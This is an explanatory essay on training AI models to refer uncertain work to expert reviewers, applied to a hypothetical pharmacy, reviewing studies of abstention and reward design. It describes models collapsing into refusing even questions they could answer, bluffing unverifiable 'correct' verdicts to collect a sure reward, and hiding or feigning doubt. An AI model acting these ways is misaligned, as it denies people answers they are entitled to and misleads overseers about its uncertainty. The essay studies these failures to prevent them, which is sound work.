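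*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* replaces the flat charge with a reward for asking useful questions. It also trains the answering model, Qwen3 32B. Each task lacks three to five pieces of information the model needs. A question that targets one of these gaps earns 0.3, while an irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the model also earns a reward equal to the share of gaps it asked about.

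If we count only the rewards for single questions, asking raises the expected reward when the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, each new gap the model hits also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. The scheme therefore encourages the model to ask even when it is far from sure that the question will help. After training, the model also solved more tasks, although the reward had no term for solving them. The experiment used a language model in place of the human.

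A reward like this suits models that start out asking too little. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. A flat charge on questions would have further reduced such a model's incentive to ask.

The scheme is safer in the benchmark than it would be in a pharmacy. A pharmacy model could create new gaps by writing careless drafts and so earn more, but in the benchmark annotators set the gaps in advance, so the model can't add any.

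### Withdrawing the expert during training

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, give full credit for answers that a model reaches with expert help and don't reduce the reward when it consults, but they gradually withdraw the help. The model can question up to three copies of a larger model while it works on a mathematics problem. The system passes on each reply with a probability of 1 divided by the number of the training step, so about one reply in ten gets through at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. The number of turns the model may take also shrinks.

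Song and colleagues train the answering model and test it without experts. Its average score on three sets of competition problems was 64.1, compared with 59.2 for a model that trained without help. When the experts were copies of the untrained model, the score was 58.9, so the benefit depended on experts that could add something. Early in training, its answers were shorter than those of the model without help, which the researchers attribute to its delegating part of its reasoning. Later its answers became longer. This is to be expected if a model makes less effort when help is available and returns to its earlier effort when help is withdrawn, though length is only a rough measure of effort.

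A pharmacy could copy this method without withholding corrections from patients. The nurse would always receive the pharmacist's version, but the training program would use it for the reward on only a share r of referrals, chosen at random. On the rest, it would give the model draft credit. With no review charge, referring a draft with p = 0.3 would then earn

0.95r + 0.3(1 − r).

At s = 0.6, this has to be above 0.72 to prevent hiding and below 0.86 to prevent feigning. Any r between about 0.65 and 0.86 satisfies both conditions. Unlike a charge, the mixture also gives the model some reward for accuracy in the drafts it refers, because it can't predict which ones will receive draft credit.

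Reducing r to nearly zero, as EAPO's schedule does, would put it below the lower limit for the pharmacy's model and make hiding doubt more rewarding than referral. Song and colleagues can withdraw the experts completely because their model works alone after training, but the pharmacy will still depend on its model to refer the hard cases.

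## Why training can overshoot even when the payoffs are right

A review charge in the workable range makes careful work and honest reports the model's best policy. But training makes small changes to an existing model, towards whichever sampled answers scored higher, so it may never find that policy. A model can end up referring nearly everything to reviewers, even if it would score higher by releasing the drafts it can get right. The best evidence for this comes from models that learn to abstain or to make claims nobody can check.

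### How answering dies out

Under the scheme that pays +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the best policy is Chow's rule. Che and colleagues show why training on this scheme can instead produce a model that answers nothing. They treat abstaining as a discrete action, so the model first either declines or begins an answer. Let u be the probability that it answers and v the log-odds, ln(u/(1 − u)). If a model could adjust v separately for each question, training would change it at a rate proportional to

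u(1 − u)[(1 + λ)p − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The part (1 + λ)p − λ is the average reward for answering. The last term comes from a penalty that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its original version. In that term, v₀ is the original log-odds and β is the strength of the penalty.

Both parts are multiplied by u(1 − u), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. As answering becomes rare, the reward and the pull towards the original model both weaken, though developers might have counted on that pull to prevent a collapse.

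If the model could adjust its decision on each question separately, this would only slow training, and the model would still learn to answer nearly all the questions it should. In Che and colleagues' analysis, a collapse happens only if the model can abstain during training, answering everything loses reward on average, and all questions share the parameters that turn a limited internal signal of confidence into a decision.

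Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82, and suppose four-fifths of the questions have p = 0.25 and the rest have p = 0.95. Answering loses about 3.1 on each hard question and gains about 0.7 on each easy one. At first the model answers nearly everything, so the hard questions dominate the updates, and because the parameters are shared, the model becomes less likely to answer the easy questions too. Once it has nearly stopped answering, the gains from easy questions are too rare to reverse the trend quickly. Training still appears to be working, because the average reward has risen from about −2.4 to 0.

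Che and colleagues tested this on general-knowledge questions with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They built a training set much like the one in this example and tracked 500 other questions that the model nearly always got right. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates. By update 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

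A control run for each removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's contribution to the update was exactly zero and the pull towards the original model was negligible.

In its only run, the larger model collapsed by update 10, stayed near a 0.0001 probability of answering for about 6,000 updates, and then recovered. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. A collapse need not be permanent, but few developers would train for thousands of updates hoping for a recovery.

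The researchers chose the question mix to meet their conditions, and they made the model decide with its first word whether to answer or abstain. They note that other groups have reduced made-up answers with a penalty of 1 and seen no runaway abstention, probably because answering everything didn't lose reward on those groups' data. The theory might also explain why Jha and colleagues' Granite model came to abstain on every medical question, since answering them all would have earned less reward than abstaining.

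### When normalisation erases the penalty

These collapses happened without the usual division by the group's standard deviation. The division adds a separate problem because, as He and colleagues found, it erases the size of the gap between two rewards. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. A right answer earns 1 and has an advantage of about +2.65, while a wrong answer earns −4.5 and has an advantage of about −2.65. The effective penalty is therefore 1 instead of 4.5, and the model learns to answer whenever p is above 0.5 instead of 0.82.

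This happens once the model answers less than about once per group. Che and colleagues found that, in that range, changing the designed penalty did not change the direction or size of the updates. Discarding groups in which every attempt abstains and sampling new ones doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty's effect.

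The same could happen with referral. If seven attempts each earned exactly 0.70 for a referral, a single released draft would have an advantage of +2.65 if it was right and −2.65 if it was wrong. Training would then make release more likely whenever p was above one half, even though referral has the higher expected payoff until p reaches 0.70, or 0.80 if the draft takes effort.

### Keeping abstention out of training

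Che and colleagues' repair requires an answer and a confidence report on every training question. The reward in their experiments was the Brier reward plus 2 for a right answer:

2y + 1 − (y − r)².

The system applies a threshold to the reported confidence, r, only at deployment. Abstaining never earns reward in training, so the model can't converge on abstaining. The weight on correctness must be above 1 for the reward to be strictly non-hackable, meaning that an honest model always earns more for a better answer.

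On the same mix of questions, this raised the smaller model's coverage (the share of answerable questions whose confidence cleared the threshold) from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. However, the researchers used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they didn't test confidence that the model states in words. They also graded answers by program, and a grader that gives credit for vague answers would weaken the result.

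Moving the threshold into training can bring the problem back, even with a proper score. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant for every report below a threshold of 0.75. The learned confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there, because lowering it further didn't change the score. Output credit creates a similar flat region for drafts that go to the independent expert.

Applying the threshold outside the model also means the model doesn't have to weigh the penalty itself. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, but the models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), researchers using a test called RiskEval also found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated penalty changed, but that applying a threshold to the models'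 stated confidence afterwards improved the results.

To apply this repair, the pharmacy would train the model with draft credit and leave referral out of the reward. It would need reliable grades for confident drafts as well as doubtful ones. If it trains on live cases, it could base rewards only on a random sample of drafts, which the pharmacist grades regardless of the model's reported confidence. Doubtful drafts would still go to her for correction, but the model would get no reward for referring them.

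In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the safe option in training and change the objective instead. The safe option, or fallback, can be abstaining, undoing changes or handing the task to another model, so it is close to referral. They first trained a small network to solve mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a smaller reward for walking to a safe square that was easy to reach. With one standard algorithm, the network learned to ignore the safe square when the fallback reward was 0.1, and to go there every time at every tested reward of 0.3 or more. Training worked better when the fallback reward stayed below the network's current success rate.

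Their method maximises a weighted sum of the logarithm of the chance of success and the logarithm of the chance of avoiding an error. The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the rest fall back, that success gets seven times the advantage that each success gets when four of eight succeed. Under the ordinary reward, without division by the standard deviation, the ratio is only 1.75. But if none of the eight succeeds, there is still no success to reinforce.

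On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with training for success alone, and lowered right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The method also gave better combinations of right and wrong answers than a model trained to report confidence with a threshold applied afterwards. But that comparison gave correctness a weight of 1, and Che and colleagues recommend a higher weight, so it is unclear which repair is better.

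### A race between bluffing and learning

A model can earn a sure reward by abstaining or by making a claim that nobody can check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model has to say whether a short program is correct. It can call the program buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker can confirm, or call the program correct, which no test can fully confirm. The model earns r for answering "buggy" with a valid failing input and b for answering "correct", even when it is bluffing about a buggy program.

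If the model finds a valid input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average. Attempts should then survive training if pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a more exact condition for a single update to make the model more honest:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Programs that always get the same verdict have zero weight because their groups allow no comparison between bluffing and trying.

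Training reinforces the verdict "correct" on programs that really are correct, which also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. The term κ measures this effect. It is larger when the model's verdict is still uncertain on many correct programs and when an update on one kind of program strongly affects the other. It shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs.

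They tested the simpler comparison, pr/b against 1, on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In the puzzles, written in the logic language Datalog, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Claiming that it did earned the guaranteed reward, even without a valid proof. In mathematics, answering "I don't know" earned that reward. The table gives the nearest ratios pr/b at which every run collapsed and at which every run survived, for models trained at one ratio from the start. A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time, and collapsed if it did so at most 20%.

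| Task and model | Starting p | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse because the model improved during training. To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov added a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability equal to the starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts didn't increase it.

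At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, all four runs with a real checker fell below 50% honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs with random rewards ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1 before attempts stopped. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. The same process could also explain the temporary jump in abstention in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

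The outcome of training can depend on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, two runs with the checker looked alike for the first 30 updates, but after 100 updates the model was 76% honest in one and 35% honest in the other.

Training overshot badly in the mathematics runs. The payoffs break even at a penalty of about 2.3 for a wrong answer. At four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

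### Paying too much for the honest verdict

Runs with a ratio just above 1 can also start badly, because κ is large at first. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 updates, then rose to 39% by update 100. Training the coder on buggy programs alone, which removes κ, made the share rise from the start, but within 30 updates the coder was also calling every correct program buggy.

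Because training on one kind of program also affects verdicts on the other, raising the payoff ratio helps only up to a point. By their estimate, the reward for finding bugs should outweigh the reward for recognising correct programs above a ratio of about 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, both models recognised correct programs about as often as before. At 3, they wrongly reported bugs in more of the correct programs, and the share they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for the coder and from 74% to 52% for Phi.

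Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward and lowering it once the model's success rate, p, is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower reward. For the three-step puzzles, they first rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to rewards that would have given the original model a pr/b of 0.92. Three runs from the improved model ended between 78% and 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used those rewards from the start.

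The improved model had also received 200 extra updates, so the comparison doesn't hold total training constant. A test on the two-step puzzles helps isolate the checker's role. After 100 generous updates with the checker, the model stayed at least 89% honest when the reward was cut. With random rewards during those 100 updates instead, the model fell to 29% honest before recovering to 83%. Each condition was run once, and no model in the study had more than four billion parameters.

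### The same dynamics with an expert

Nobody has tested these results on expert review, so applying them to the pharmacy is an inference. A referral that reliably earns credit corresponds to the sure payment. Releasing a careful draft corresponds to the attempt, because it earns credit only if the draft is right.

Suppose that released answers are checked accurately, corrected answers earn full credit, and a referral to the independent expert earns 0.70 after a review charge of 0.25. Let p be the chance that careful work on a solvable draft is right. Releasing the draft earns p minus 0.10 for effort, so it beats referral only when p is above 0.80. Once p reaches 0.90, releasing earns 0.80. But if p is only 0.75 when training starts, releasing earns 0.65 and the updates favour referral. The model then has to raise p above 0.80 before those updates lead it to stop releasing such drafts.

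The credit rule affects the model's chances in this race. Under output credit with the independent expert, the model can learn only from the shrinking number of drafts it releases. Under draft credit, it also learns from the drafts it refers, so unlike a model that abstains, it can keep improving after it stops releasing any.

Hard cases could cause an early dip like the one on programs. With equal numbers of solvable and hard cases, and careful work already right 90% of the time on the solvable ones, the average rewards are:

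| Policy | Charge of 0.25 | Charge of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every draft | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Refer every draft | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Release solvable cases, refer hard ones | 0.75 | 0.625 |

At charges of 0.25 and 0.50, both well inside the workable range of 0.15 to 0.65, sorting the cases earns the most. But a model that doesn't yet distinguish the two kinds of case would start by moving towards whichever blanket policy earns more, which is referring everything at 0.25 and releasing everything at 0.50. The two policies earn the same at 0.40. A charge that is too high for this stage resembles the ceiling on programs, because the reward for releasing solvable drafts also encourages the model to release hard ones.

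The developers could instead start with a high review charge and lower it later, the reverse of EAPO's gradual withdrawal of experts. But a high charge could teach the pharmacy's model to hide doubt on hard cases, especially if the checks are weak. It would be safer to begin by rewarding drafts only for being right, with no credit for referral. The developers could then introduce referral credit once careful drafts on solvable cases earn more than a referral, which requires p above 0.80 at a charge of 0.25.

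### What to log during training

Average reward is a poor warning sign of excessive referral because it can rise as the problem gets worse. Suppose there are 800 solvable cases and 200 hard ones, and the model gets full credit for corrected answers with no penalty for referring. Average reward then rises from 0.83 when the model refers only the hard cases to 0.95 when it refers them all. The referral rate, the accuracy of the drafts it refers, and the accuracy of all its drafts with review switched off are much more informative. The table shows how these figures would change in the same example.

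| What the model does | Referral rate | Accuracy of referred drafts | Accuracy with review off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases properly | 20% | 30% | 78% |
| Refers everything but still works | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Refers everything and stops working | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Hides doubt on half the hard cases | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| Learns to solve half the hard cases | 10% | 30% | 84% |

A falling referral rate can therefore mean that the model has improved or that it now reports less of its uncertainty, and only the last column shows which. The pharmacy can measure that column without risk to patients by scoring drafts on a fixed set of past questions with known answers. Keeping the set fixed also prevents changes in the incoming cases from being mistaken for changes in the model.

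Che and colleagues' models collapsed within ten updates, so a weekly check could miss the entire collapse. But some of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs recovered from deep dips, so an early rise in referrals isn't always a reason to stop. Recovery is more likely if the model still releases some solvable drafts and those drafts are becoming more accurate.

The model's internal state may provide another warning. Before training the model on the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to predict the true verdict from its activations. In ten collapsed runs, the model came to give nearly all the puzzles the same verdict. Yet when the same classifier was given a random pair of puzzles with different true answers, it still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. A developer could check whether internal signals still separate good drafts from bad ones when the confidence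 reports no longer do.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* uses two measures that would also suit referrals. Precision is the share of a model's questions that address a real gap in its information, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a precision of 54.3%, but GPT-5.4's recall was 22.7% and Claude's was 61.2%. For the pharmacy, precision would be the share of referred drafts that were wrong, which the pharmacist's verdicts already show. Recall would be the share of all wrong drafts that the model referred, and measuring it on live cases requires random audits.
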